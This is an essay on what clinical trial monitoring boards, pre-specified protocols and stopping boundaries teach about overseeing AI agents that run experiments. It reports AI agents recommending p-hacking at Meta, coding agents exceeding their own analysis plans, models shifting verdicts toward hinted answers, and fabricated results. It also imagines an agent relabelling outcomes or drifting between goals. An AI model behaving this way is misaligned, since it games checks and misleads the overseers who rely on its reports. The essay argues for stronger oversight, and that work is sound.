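# What clinical trial monitoring teaches about supervising AI agents that run experiments

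## Trial monitoring boards and AI agents that run experiments

Clinical trial monitoring means watching an experiment on people while it is running, so that someone can change or stop it if it is hurting them. The main way to do this is through a monitoring board, a small independent group that sees the results long before the doctors, the patients or the company paying for the trial. Some trials have had such boards since the early 1960s. AI systems have now begun to run experiments too. They choose something to try, operate the equipment, read the result and decide what to try next. Some work in robotic laboratories, where a bad experiment usually ruins a tray of samples. Others work on live software products, where the experiments are on the people using the product.

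### A trial in miniature

Suppose a company has made a tablet that it hopes will prevent second heart attacks. It recruits patients at 100 hospitals, 4,000 people in all, who have survived a first heart attack. A computer randomly assigns 2,000 of them to take the tablet and 2,000 to take a placebo, which looks the same but contains no drug. The random assignment makes this a randomised trial. Since only chance decided who got the drug, the groups should start out much alike, even in ways nobody recorded, so a large difference between them later probably comes from the tablet.

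Before the first patient joins, the company writes a protocol that sets out who may take part, what they will take, what the staff will measure and how the statisticians will analyse it. The protocol also names a primary outcome, the one result used to decide whether the tablet worked. In this trial, it is a heart attack or death within three years. The company is the trial's sponsor, which US regulations define as whoever "takes responsibility for and initiates" the investigation. The doctors who treat and follow the patients are the investigators. Any medical problem during the trial, from a rash to a stroke, counts as an adverse event, whether or not the tablet caused it. The trial is blinded, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, so that hope and worry cannot affect how patients report symptoms or how doctors treat them.

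Blinding can hide signs of harm from the people running a trial. Suppose that after a year 45 of the 4,000 patients have had strokes. That is less than one for every two hospitals, and people with bad hearts do have strokes, so no investigator has much reason for alarm. The sponsor, also blinded, sees a total that is about what it expected. Neither can see that 30 of the strokes were in patients on the tablet and 15 in patients on the placebo. If the tablet had no effect on strokes, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4 times in 100. The split doesn't prove harm, but anyone who saw it would want to think hard about continuing the trial.

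The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction in its guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). For a few adverse events, such as agranulocytosis (a collapse in the white blood cells that fight infection), a single case may be enough to implicate the drug. Some older people would have heart attacks without the drug, so the only way to tell whether it is causing them is to compare rates between the groups.

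### What a monitoring board does

The monitoring board exists to make that comparison. FDA calls it a data monitoring committee and describes it as a group of people with relevant expertise who regularly review a trial's accumulating data and recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. It also sets up the board and pays its members, who should otherwise have no stake in the outcome and no part in running the trial.

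Often only the board has access to the unblinded results, which show what each group received. It looks at benefit as well as harm because it cannot judge one without the other. For example, fifteen extra strokes are less of a reason to stop the trial if the tablet has also prevented sixty deaths. The board may recommend stopping because the treatment is harmful, because it does not work, or because it clearly works and the placebo group is missing out.

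*Data and Safety Monitoring*, a chapter by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues in a textbook from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives monitoring three purposes: to protect the people in the trial, to protect patients with the same condition outside it, and to make sure the results will be informative. These purposes can conflict. A board that stopped the trial at the first safety scare would protect the 4,000 participants but might leave everyone else without an answer about the tablet, and another sponsor would then have to repeat the trial with another few thousand people.

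The formal idea of a trial monitoring board dates from 1967, when an outside advisory group to the NIH delivered what became known as the Greenberg report. According to FDA's summary, the report argued that someone has to review results as they come in to keep participants safe, but that people closely involved in designing and running a trial cannot be fully objective about its early results and should not see them unblinded, so the job has to go to outsiders. The first boards monitored large, publicly funded trials that ran at many hospitals and measured whether patients lived or died. Drug companies adopted the practice more widely in the 1990s, while statisticians were developing methods that allow planned early looks at the data without raising the overall false positive rate, the chance of declaring an effect when there is none.

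Ethics committees and site monitors are easy to confuse with a monitoring board. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, decides before a trial starts whether its risks are reasonable and as small as they can be. It keeps some responsibility afterwards, but it generally sees only blinded data, so in the invented trial it would see the total of 45 strokes but not how many occurred in each group. Site monitors, whom the sponsor usually employs or hires, check individual patient records and whether each hospital is following the protocol. They should also stay blinded. A treatment could therefore be causing strokes even if the trial fully satisfied both its ethics committee and its site monitors.

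US rules require a monitoring board only for certain emergency research in which some patients cannot give consent, for instance because they arrive unconscious. For other trials, FDA's advice is not binding, though the agency strongly recommends a board wherever participants risk death or serious illness. The 2024 guidance is a draft. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a later commentary from a company that serves trial sponsors, describes it as neither final nor in effect, which leaves FDA's 2006 guidance in place.

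Smaller or safer trials often do without a monitoring board. Morain and colleagues list two acceptable alternatives: a single independent monitor, or a written plan under which a named member of the study team checks conduct and results. They say the protocol must include the plan and the ethics committee must approve it. FDA acknowledges that a board may be of little use when a trial enrols and finishes quickly, because the trial can end before the board meets. It suggests building pauses into such trials, for example before each dose increase.

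### What counts as an experimenting agent

An experimenting agent is an AI system that repeatedly proposes an intervention, applies it to a real system, measures what happens, and uses the result to decide what to do next. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it, and corresponds to a trial's sponsor.

An agent that searches hospital records for signs that a drug prevents strokes is not running an experiment. It may well be wrong, and a doctor may act on its error, but no patient was given the drug so that the agent could learn from the result. An agent that answers complaints and issues refunds is not running an experiment either. It acts on the world and can do damage, but it is following instructions and makes no comparison, so a monitoring board would have no results to review. This second agent can easily start experimenting, however, if it varies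 the size of its refunds and keeps whichever offer quiets the most customers, perhaps without anyone at the operator having decided that it should.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to an automated laboratory and had it look for cheaper ways to make protein in cell-free mixtures, which contain a cell's protein-making machinery without the living cell. The system designed and ran experiments in repeated rounds, and cut the cost per gram by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result. It tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, or roughly 600 a day, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

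At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, people and machines share the work of running experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that an AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next round, while people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. The laboratory also has a halting rule, which is any rule that pauses or ends an experiment. Everything stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault from bed.

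That rule catches broken equipment but not wrong conclusions, which were the A-Lab's best-known problem. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. Biology adds faults that set off no alarm, such as the silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and drift over time listed in *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026). In trial terms, the A-Lab has something like a site monitor, but readers of the published paper found the problem in its results.

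### AutoDNA

A more ambitious system, AutoDNA from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. It is a molecular biology laboratory in which a group of AI agents carries out requests made in ordinary language. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, the agents search the literature, choose reagents, design a procedure, write the code that drives the instruments, run the experiment, analyse the results and revise the procedure for another attempt. To make this possible, the team divided each instrument's abilities into small units, each with a plain-language description and a standard way to call it from code. Other software checks the programs, tracks the instruments and schedules the work.

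In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and recovered it. It encoded the data, synthesised, preserved and sequenced the strands, and decoded the sequence, using 11,382 separate hardware operations. The team also demonstrated it on nucleic acid tests, DNA synthesis with enzymes, and cancer detection.

In earlier automated laboratories, 江 explains, experts usually configured the instruments, fixed the experimental steps and set the rules for optimising them, while AI helped with single stages such as searching the literature or analysing data. Those experts were in effect writing a protocol. AutoDNA's agents write their own protocol and rewrite it as results arrive. The designers wanted that flexibility, and it is sensible for an optimisation problem, but it removes the document that a trial's overseers would check the experiment against.

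*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, handled a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only nucleic acids, with no cells or animals. Turner adds that the paper does not establish that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work or measure how much help a novice would get.

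The sharpest doubt Turner reports comes from the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, who thinks people drop out of the loop once they start the operation: "You can't keep track of it." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a human must authorise and a way to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen concedes quite a lot here, but leaves open who would monitor the experiments, what they would look at, and what finding would require them to pause one.

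AutoDNA runs its code in simulation before touching the instruments, which can catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in place. Turner, following a commentary by James Zou, separates this kind of operational safety from biosecurity, because a procedure can run without error and still produce something nobody should have made. Turner proposes screening each experiment, controlling who has access, and recording who authorised what. All three measures would be familiar to an ethics committee, but they apply before an experiment starts, so they would not help with one that looked harmless when it was proposed and became dangerous thousands of operations later.

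### Who fills the roles

Setting a trial beside an agent's experiment, with AutoDNA as the main case, gives the following picture.

| Role in a trial | Who holds it in a trial | Who holds it when an agent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A company or public agency | The operator |
| Author of the protocol | The sponsor, before the first patient joins | The agent, which may revise the procedure after every result |
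| Investigator | Doctors at each hospital | The agent and its robots, with people on call for faults |
| Participant | Patients | Samples in a laboratory; users on a live product |
| Ethics committee | An institutional review board | Empty; critics propose screening each experiment |
| Site monitor | The sponsor's staff or contractors, blinded | Partly filled by software that checks code and tracks instruments |
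| Monitoring board | Independent experts with unblinded results | Empty |

"Empty" here means only that neither 江 nor Turner describes an independent person whose job is to read the results of the agents' experiments as they come in. A university laboratory still has safety rules and people who enforce them, and the Shanghai team could presumably switch its machine off.

The table also shows that an experimenting agent combines three roles that a trial deliberately assigns to different people: writing the plan, carrying it out and seeing the comparative results. The agent is never blinded, because it needs each result to choose the next step. By the reasoning of the Greenberg report, that makes it the wrong party to judge whether its own experiment should continue.

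The Greenberg report addresses the bias that comes from human attachment to a treatment, after people have put their careers, hopes and years of work into it. An AI agent might have no such attachment, but the objective it optimises can bias its reading of the evidence just as much.

### Trial design as a model for research loops

Researchers who broadly favour autonomous science provide evidence for this last point. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that agents are prone to satisfying the measure they are given while missing its purpose. They cite findings that leading models sometimes fabricate experimental results. They also expect agents to find statistical loopholes, for example by trying many analyses until one comes out positive.

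Their paper is mainly about money and equipment. They argue that when AI makes hypotheses almost free, the means to test them will be scarce, and science will need markets and institutions to decide which ideas get tested. Drawing on medicine, they propose validating ideas in stages, first on a computer, then in small studies, and at full scale only when the evidence justifies the expense. They suggest that the design of randomised trials may help to shape autonomous research loops in other fields, "with some domain-specific adjustments."

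They do not list those adjustments, but they explain what makes trials unusual. Trials work on very different principles from rapid A/B testing, in which a software company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the better one. Doing that to patients would be impossible in practice and unethical. Doctors may randomise patients only when experts are unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Many people dislike the idea of continuous experimentation in health care. Volunteers are few, and more personalised treatments would divide them into smaller groups. Agents also cannot speed up biology, so it takes years to show that a treatment for a chronic disease works, however quickly someone thought of it.

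These reasons explain why AI will not speed up trials very much, but they are weaker reasons against borrowing from trials. The scarcity of volunteers, for example, has no bearing on whether an agent's results should be reviewed independently. The slowness of trials does matter, because a monitoring board depends on it. A three-year trial leaves time to collect the data, call a meeting and argue. A board that met monthly during the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiments would have met about twice, with some 18,000 new mixtures to consider each time. Experiments on protein yields don't need a board, but an agent could experiment on the users of a popular product at a similar rate.

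Tomašev and colleagues exclude research on human subjects from their scope because they assume human experts would always direct it. That assumption is reasonable for drug trials but doubtful for A/B tests, which also involve people and which an agent can run from start to finish.

Most of the safeguards they do propose apply before or after an experiment. An independent agent would screen DNA sequences before a laboratory made them. Automated ethics checks would clear routine, low-risk studies and pass the difficult ones to human committees. Other laboratories would earn a bounty for trying to replicate a finding, and reviewers would examine an agent's records to establish who was to blame for a failure. They say a "key design challenge" for oversight in general is keeping human experts able to review every case meaningfully as the volume grows. They worry about automation bias, the tendency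 to approve whatever a machine recommends, and suggest letting software settle the minor cases. Someone would still have to decide in advance which cases are minor, and monitoring boards were set up to catch adverse events that look minor when each patient is considered alone.

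## Fixing the plan before the data arrive

A monitoring board can tell that a trial has departed from its plan only if somebody has written the plan down. Pre-specification means fixing an experiment's question, measures, analysis and stopping rules before anyone can see the results. In a drug trial, the protocol records most of these decisions, whereas AutoDNA's agents keep rewriting their protocols.

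### What the plan has to settle

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of a widely used checklist for trial protocols. Its 34 items list what the people running a trial should state about their plans, without prescribing how to design the trial. A handful of these items together amount to pre-specification.

The outcome needs four details: what the staff will measure, how they will express it (as a final value, say, or a change from the start), how they will combine it across patients, and when they will measure it. "Average change in systolic blood pressure after twelve weeks" includes all four, while "blood pressure" alone is too vague. A vague outcome lets the sponsor choose what to report after the data arrive. A sponsor that promised only to study "heart health" could look at heart attacks, chest pain, hospital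 stays and cholesterol, then report whichever had improved.

The protocol also gives the number of participants and the assumptions behind that number. Experiments on software products often run for a fixed time instead, such as four weeks. Either way, the experiment should end as planned rather than on the day the results look best.

For the analysis, the checklist covers which statistical methods the trial will use, whom each analysis will include, how the statisticians will handle missing data, and what extra analyses they plan, such as comparisons within subgroups. The choice of whom to include can bias the result. If some patients stop taking the heart tablet because it makes them ill, an analysis that leaves them out will make the tablet look better than it is.

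Under item 28b, the protocol should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, who will have access to the interim results, and who will make the final decision to end the trial. Interim analyses need planning because each one adds another opportunity for a false positive.

Finally, the protocol should say how the trial's leaders will tell the relevant people about important changes. For US drug trials, the law requires more than the checklist does. The sponsor must submit a significant protocol change to the FDA, and the ethics committee must approve it, before the change takes effect. If a change removes an immediate hazard to participants, the sponsor can make it at once and report it afterwards.

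### Plans that allow for change

A plan fixed in advance can still let a trial change course. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together to agree on common rules, covers such trials in a draft guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim results, meaning that the protocol described the possible changes before the trial began.

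For example, a sponsor that cannot decide between two doses might give both to the first few hundred patients, drop one at an interim analysis and continue with the other. Before starting, it would have to specify the number and timing of the interim analyses, the kind of change it might make, the rule it expects to follow, the statistical methods, and how it will protect the integrity of the trial. ICH warns that the false positive rate can more than double if a trial changes its target size in response to an early estimate of the drug's effect and the statisticians then analyse the results with ordinary methods.

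The rule for choosing a dose can leave room for judgment. Suppose the plan was to keep whichever dose worked better, but the two work about equally well and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the decision departs from the expected rule, and says the plan should list the factors that might justify a departure. If a method is valid only when everyone follows the rule exactly, the protocol should state this.

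E20 still appears to be a draft. FDA's web page for the guideline, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labelled "Not for implementation." Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* reports that ICH's assembly finalised a different guideline, on good clinical practice, in mid-2026. GMP Publishing's *ICH* news page reports that the November 2026 assembly in Prague adopted a guideline on stability testing "among other things", but does not mention E20.

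*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports drug companies' complaint that the draft seems to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one. They are probably right, and ICH seems to intend this. In the draft, ICH asks for a "clear and compelling justification" and says that changes in confirmatory trials, the late trials meant to settle whether a treatment works, should generally be few and simple. An agent that redesigns its experiment after every result does nearly the opposite.

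### The look that Pfizer and BioNTech dropped

E20 does not cover unplanned changes, such as an amendment that a monitoring board proposes after a surprising interim result. Sponsors sometimes make such changes for good reasons, as Pfizer and BioNTech did in their 2020 coronavirus vaccine trial. The protocol called for interim analyses of whether the vaccine worked after 32, 62, 92 and 120 participants had developed Covid-19, and a final analysis after 164 had.

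On 9 November 2020, the companies announced that, after discussions with the FDA, they had decided to skip the interim analysis at 32 cases and wait for at least 62. By the time the discussions ended, the trial had 94 cases. The monitoring board then did its first interim analysis and found the vaccine more than 90 percent effective.

William Gruber, who led Pfizer's vaccine research, told the news site STAT that the companies had decided in late October to drop the interim look. Their laboratory then stopped testing participants' samples for the virus and stored them until the talks with FDA were over. FDA knew about this. So when the companies made their decision, nobody had done an interim analysis of efficacy, and the blinded companies knew only the total number of confirmed cases.

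Dropping an early look also removes a chance to declare success, so the change could not have raised the false positive rate unless the results had somehow prompted it. But without the change, the trial would probably have produced an answer in October. President Trump, who had just lost an election, accused Pfizer of holding the news back. The companies could point to the stored samples and their talks with FDA, but they would have had no such reply if they had quietly skipped the look and explained themselves afterwards.

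An operator could judge a change to an agent's experiment in the same way, by asking whether whoever proposed it had already seen the comparative results, who outside the team agreed to it, and whether it makes success easier to declare. Since the agent is never blinded, someone else needs to decide on the change.

### Why a log is not enough

An agent needs a plan even if it records everything it does. A full log is better than what most human researchers leave behind, but judging a result also requires knowing what the agent would have done with other data. Suppose the log shows that an agent ran a single analysis and left out one Tuesday's data because of a holiday. The reader cannot tell whether the agent would also have left out that Tuesday if the results had been good. A plan that specified beforehand how to treat the holiday would answer that question.

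A plan without a log is not much use either, because nobody can check whether the agent followed it. In an experiment described below, coding agents strayed far from their own plans.

### The argument for deciding first

The case for pre-specification rests on three premises:

1. The same data allow many reasonable analyses, which can give different answers.
2. The analyst would prefer one of those answers.
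3. The analyst can see the results before choosing which analysis to report.

If all three hold, the reported result will match the preferred answer more often than the evidence warrants. Pre-specification makes the analyst choose an analysis before seeing the results, so the analyst can't choose it for giving the preferred answer. It doesn't reduce the number of possible analyses or change the analyst's preferences.

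There is good evidence that reasonable analyses of the same data can disagree. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues build on an earlier project that gave 73 research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A later reanalysis found that researchers' views on immigration predicted both the models they chose and the conclusions they reported.

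Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. A test of something with no effect therefore has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding nothing. If an analyst runs 20 such tests independently, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one false positive is about 64 percent.

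Someone looking only for improvements would be fooled less often, because half of the false positives show a worsening instead. Each test then has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false improvement, so the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is about 40 percent. Analyses of the same dataset tend to overlap, which usually lowers that chance further. An analyst who names one of the 20 tests in advance and bases the decision on it alone keeps the 5 percent false positive rate, even after running the other 19.

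Searching for a significant result in this way is known as p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability that a significance test produces. It doesn't require many tests. Suppose a 14-day experiment tests a change that has no effect, and each day provides equally good, independent evidence. The chance of falsely finding an improvement is 2.5 percent. If the analyst removes the worst day after seeing the results, the chance rises to about 6 percent. Removing the two worst days raises it to about 12 percent, and an analyst can usually find something unusual about two days to justify excluding them.

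### Meta's ABTest Agent

An AI agent at Meta, which owns Facebook, recommended doing just that. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the ABTest Agent, which helps Meta's staff retrieve, check and interpret the results of A/B tests. The agent has the analyst's role in the argument above, though it is not a full experimenting agent because people still decide whether to launch a change.

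Its designers worried mainly about language models making up numbers. They let the model choose which procedures to run and in what order, but fixed code computes every quantity it reports. The agent has 97 skills, which are sets of instructions for particular jobs, and 52 of them are for establishing or restoring trust in a result. Seventeen deal with statistical validity alone. Separate software rejects any draft of a shared report that is missing a section or has a table that does not trace back to an approved analysis tool.

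Even so, in "a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had asked for this more or less openly. One asked whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the treatment group's result was significant. Another named a date whose removal would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it. Daley and colleagues say that such prompts occasionally worked.

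The fixed code could not prevent this, because it correctly calculated whatever comparison the model chose, and the fault was in the choice. The agent also made it easier to keep trying other measures and time windows, because it returns each new comparison in seconds. An analyst who needed hours for each one might have given up after three or four.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone saw the results. Under the audit's rules, people may look anywhere when debugging, but launch decisions should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment. This is pre-specification, but the audit finds violations only after the agent has given its advice. Daley and colleagues show that p-hacking occurs in real use, but they do not report how many sessions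 contained it or whether the audit has reduced it.

They also describe a case that shows why a flat ban on late exclusions would be a mistake. A user asked the agent to investigate a strange measurement, and within ten minutes it found that the system was counting some events twice on days when versions of the experiment rotated. Correcting or excluding those days would be justified because of how the system recorded the data, whichever group the days favoured. A reviewer could approve the exclusion without seeing which group it helped, which seems a fair test for any exclusion.

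### Experiments on AI analysts

Meta's users often pushed for a particular answer, so the sessions don't show how much of the problem came from the agent. Researchers have tested this by varying what they ask AI systems to do.

Asher and colleagues, in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), studied two widely used coding agents in 640 sessions. Daley and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that coding agents that refuse to p-hack may comply when someone reframes the request. The second Meta user's request for "valid reasons" is a reframing of this kind. An operator who sees an agent refuse a blunt request therefore cannot assume that it will refuse a polite one.

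Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether better analysts are also steadier. They invented data on the prices of medical procedures at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. They built the effect of the mergers into the data, so they knew the right answer, which was not possible in the project with 73 human teams. They gave the task to fourteen language models, sometimes with neutral instructions and sometimes with hints about which result would be welcome. The hints didn't change the data or the question, so a sound analyst would have ignored them.

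The models most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral instructions were often the most likely to abandon it when given a hint. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same abilities may explain both. A model that can analyse the data in many ways has more ways to reach the answer someone wants, and a model that interprets instructions well may also infer what the person giving them hopes to hear. This result comes from one task, with models available in early 2026, and newer models may do better. But it counts against the assumption that the problem will disappear as models become more capable.

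The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues is more reassuring in some ways. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and ran each agent 20 times independently. The agents mostly reached estimates and conclusions similar to those of the human teams. Prompts that gave them a researcher's prior opinion changed some of their methods but had no meaningful effect on their estimates or conclusions.

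When a prompt explicitly asked for confirmation of the hypothesis, Claude Code ran much the same analyses and its estimates changed relatively little, but its written verdicts changed substantially. Codex hardly responded to the same prompt. Susceptibility to such a prompt therefore varies between agents, and an operator would have to test the particular agent it uses.

Each agent had also written a plan before starting. Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran an average of 53. Codex planned about 19 and averaged 18, though individual runs ranged from 2 to 58. Human teams also ran nearly twice as many models as they had planned. Extra models can be legitimate checks on a result, and most of Claude Code's found no significant effect. Still, a plan does not constrain an agent much when the agent both writes and enforces it.

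These studies suggest that a plan should also include the rule for reaching a verdict from the numbers, since a hint can change the agent's verdict without changing the numbers. The plan should also, they suggest, have something other than the agent apply that rule.

### The objection from exploration

Many scientists would object that discovery doesn't work this way, because nobody can plan the analysis of an effect they haven't yet imagined. The system that OpenAI and Ginkgo built to find cheaper protein mixtures succeeded because it could change direction after each round, and a protocol written on the first day would have kept it from learning most of what it did.

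The usual reply is to separate exploration from confirmation. An explorer may try anything, including analyses that would be unacceptable in a final report, as long as the result is treated only as a suggestion. Someone then fixes a plan and tests the suggestion on new data. Drug development broadly follows this pattern. ICH expects sponsors to compare a range of doses in trials before starting one meant to confirm that a dose works, and says that an adaptive design should generally not replace that earlier work.

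New data are essential because the winner of a search nearly always looks better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 20 versions of a web page, none of which makes any difference. Each will appear slightly better or worse by chance. On average, the best of the 20 will appear better by nearly 1.9 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the estimate. That is almost enough to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the agent tests that version again on new visitors, its expected advantage is zero.

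This reply works well when a second test is quick and easy, as when a laboratory can mix the winning recipe again in an afternoon. It works less well when the new data come from people, because confirmation exposes a second group to the intervention and does nothing for the first. If someone lost money in an agent's exploratory pricing experiment, treating the result as provisional does not undo the loss. Exploration can do without a fixed analysis, but when it involves people it still needs limits set in advance on what the agent may do to them and how many it may reach.

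### A plan for one experiment

Suppose the agent mentioned earlier, which answers complaints and issues refunds, works for a grocery delivery service that sells subscriptions. Customers who complain about a late delivery currently get a voucher, and the agent proposes giving them a cash refund instead. About 10 percent of complaining customers cancel within four weeks, and the operator would consider a fall to 8 percent worth the money. The plan might read as follows.

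| Part of the plan | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a cash refund lead to fewer cancellations than a voucher of the same value? |
| Primary outcome | The share of customers who cancel within 28 days of their first complaint |
| Size | 4,300 customers in each group, which gives a 90 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8 percent |
| Analysis | One comparison of the two shares at the 5 percent level, with every customer counted in the group the computer assigned |
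| Exclusions | None, except for faults in recording or payment that a reviewer confirms without seeing results by group |
| Interim look | One, by the reviewer, when half the customers have completed 28 days; only to check for harm |
| Stopping rule | Pause if repeat complaints within a week are at least 3 percentage points higher with cash refunds |
| Changes the agent may make | Pause the experiment, or enrol customers more slowly |
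| Other changes | The operator decides, after the reviewer agrees in writing |
| Verdict | Switch to cash only if cancellations are significantly lower and the stopping rule has not applied; otherwise keep vouchers |

Repeat complaints are a guardrail metric, which someone watches for damage while the experiment tries to improve a different metric. The plan does not allow the operator to stop early for success, so the interim look does not raise the chance of a false positive on cancellations. Everyone gets the full 28 days of follow-up, even if the answer seems obvious after ten.

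The agent can draft the whole plan, but it should not be able to edit the approved version. The operator could keep the plan where the agent can read it but only a named person can change it, and could also send the reviewer a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the text. The software that assigns customers to groups would not start until a person had approved the plan, and separate code would run the final analysis and apply the verdict rule.

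The definition of a cancellation needs the same protection. An agent that could relabel cancelled accounts as "paused" could change the result without changing the plan. So the operator would have to lock both the document that describes the outcome and the code that collects and labels it.

For one experiment, this takes the reviewer perhaps an hour. The difficulty begins with the next experiment. Suppose cash refunds make no difference overall but seem to help customers in one city, so the agent proposes a new experiment there, with a new plan. As long as it enrols new customers, this is a legitimate move from exploration to confirmation, and the new test has the usual 5 percent false positive rate. But an agent that keeps doing this will accumulate false positives across the whole programme, even if it follows every plan exactly.

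The questions can also drift from one experiment to the next. An agent that fails to reduce cancellations might next try to reduce complaints, and then to raise customers' ratings of the chat, because ratings are easier to improve. Even if each plan is honest and each experiment follows its plan, the later experiments could measure things that neither the operator nor its customers care about. A reviewer who sees only one plan at a time might never object.

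Drug sponsors can drift too, but they usually have months between trials when somebody may notice. An agent can write the next plan seconds after reading the last result. An operator could set an outer plan for the whole series that lists the outcomes the agent may pursue, limits the number of experiments it may run, and requires a person to write the final confirmatory test. It is not clear how tight this plan should be, because restricting the agent to questions people thought of at the start removes much of the reason for using one, while allowing whatever it finds promising does little to stop the drift.

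## Repeated looks at the data and stopping boundaries

The plan for the refund experiment allowed a single look at the results before the end, and only to check for harm. An agent could easily check every hour, and its operator might want it to, because stopping as soon as the answer is clear puts fewer people through the worse option. Trial sponsors look at results early for the same reason. But using the usual 5 percent test more than once raises the overall false positive rate above 5 percent.

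### How looking again creates false positives

Statisticians often summarise a comparison as a z-value, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Because z rises and falls as data accumulate, someone who checks repeatedly and stops the first time it passes 1.96 may be stopping at a temporary peak.

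*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how quickly the chance of a false positive grows when a treatment has no effect and researchers check the data at equal intervals, using the 5 percent threshold each time.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
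| Unlimited | 100% |

Five tests on five separate groups of patients would give a 22.6 percent chance of at least one false positive. Five looks at one trial give a lower chance because each look includes all the earlier data, so z cannot move very far between looks. Uneven spacing can raise the chance. A course table from the University of Washington (2023) puts the worst case for five looks at 22.6 percent, the same as for five separate tests.

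The last row of the table may seem surprising because more data bring the estimate closer to the truth. But more data also shrink the standard error, and z is the estimate divided by its standard error. Each time the data grow a hundredfold, the old data make up only 1 percent of the total, so z is almost a fresh draw with a new 5 percent chance of passing the threshold. If the experiment never ends, z will eventually pass it.

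Bayesian methods don't by themselves prevent repeated looks from raising the false positive rate. A common Bayesian rule stops an experiment once the calculated probability that the treatment is better passes 97.5 percent. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks and a target of 2.5 percent false positives in the favourable direction. Repeated significance tests gave a rate of 14.8 percent, and the Bayesian rule gave 13.5 percent. To meet the target, the Bayesian rule needed a threshold of about 99.8 percent. An operator that has promised to control the false positive rate cannot use the unadjusted rule, though some Bayesians would reply that this rate is the wrong thing to control.

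### Clofibrate in the Coronary Drug Project

The Coronary Drug Project, which began in 1966, gave 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack either a placebo or one of five drug treatments meant to change the fats in their blood. One of the drugs was clofibrate. Paul Canner describes the monitoring in a chapter of *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, edited by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006).

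Canner plots the z-value comparing deaths on clofibrate and placebo at two-month intervals. It passed 1.96 in the drug's favour three times in the first 30 months. The monitoring committee did not stop the trial. Its members knew that with repeated looks and five drugs to compare, the chance of at least one false positive might be 30 or 35 percent. When follow-up ended in 1974, 25.5 percent of the men on clofibrate and 25.4 percent of those on placebo had died.

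If the committee had applied the 5 percent test at each look, it would have stopped the trial and announced that clofibrate saved lives. Doctors would then have given the drug to many more men, and another trial with a placebo group would have been hard to justify.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the false positive rate for the whole trial is 5 percent. A stopping boundary lists the z-value required at each look. Statisticians developed three main kinds in the 1970s, and for five equally spaced looks they require the following z-values.

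| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 4.56 (p = 0.000005) | 3.00 (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 2.41 (p = 0.016) | 3.23 (p = 0.001) | 3.00 (p = 0.003) |
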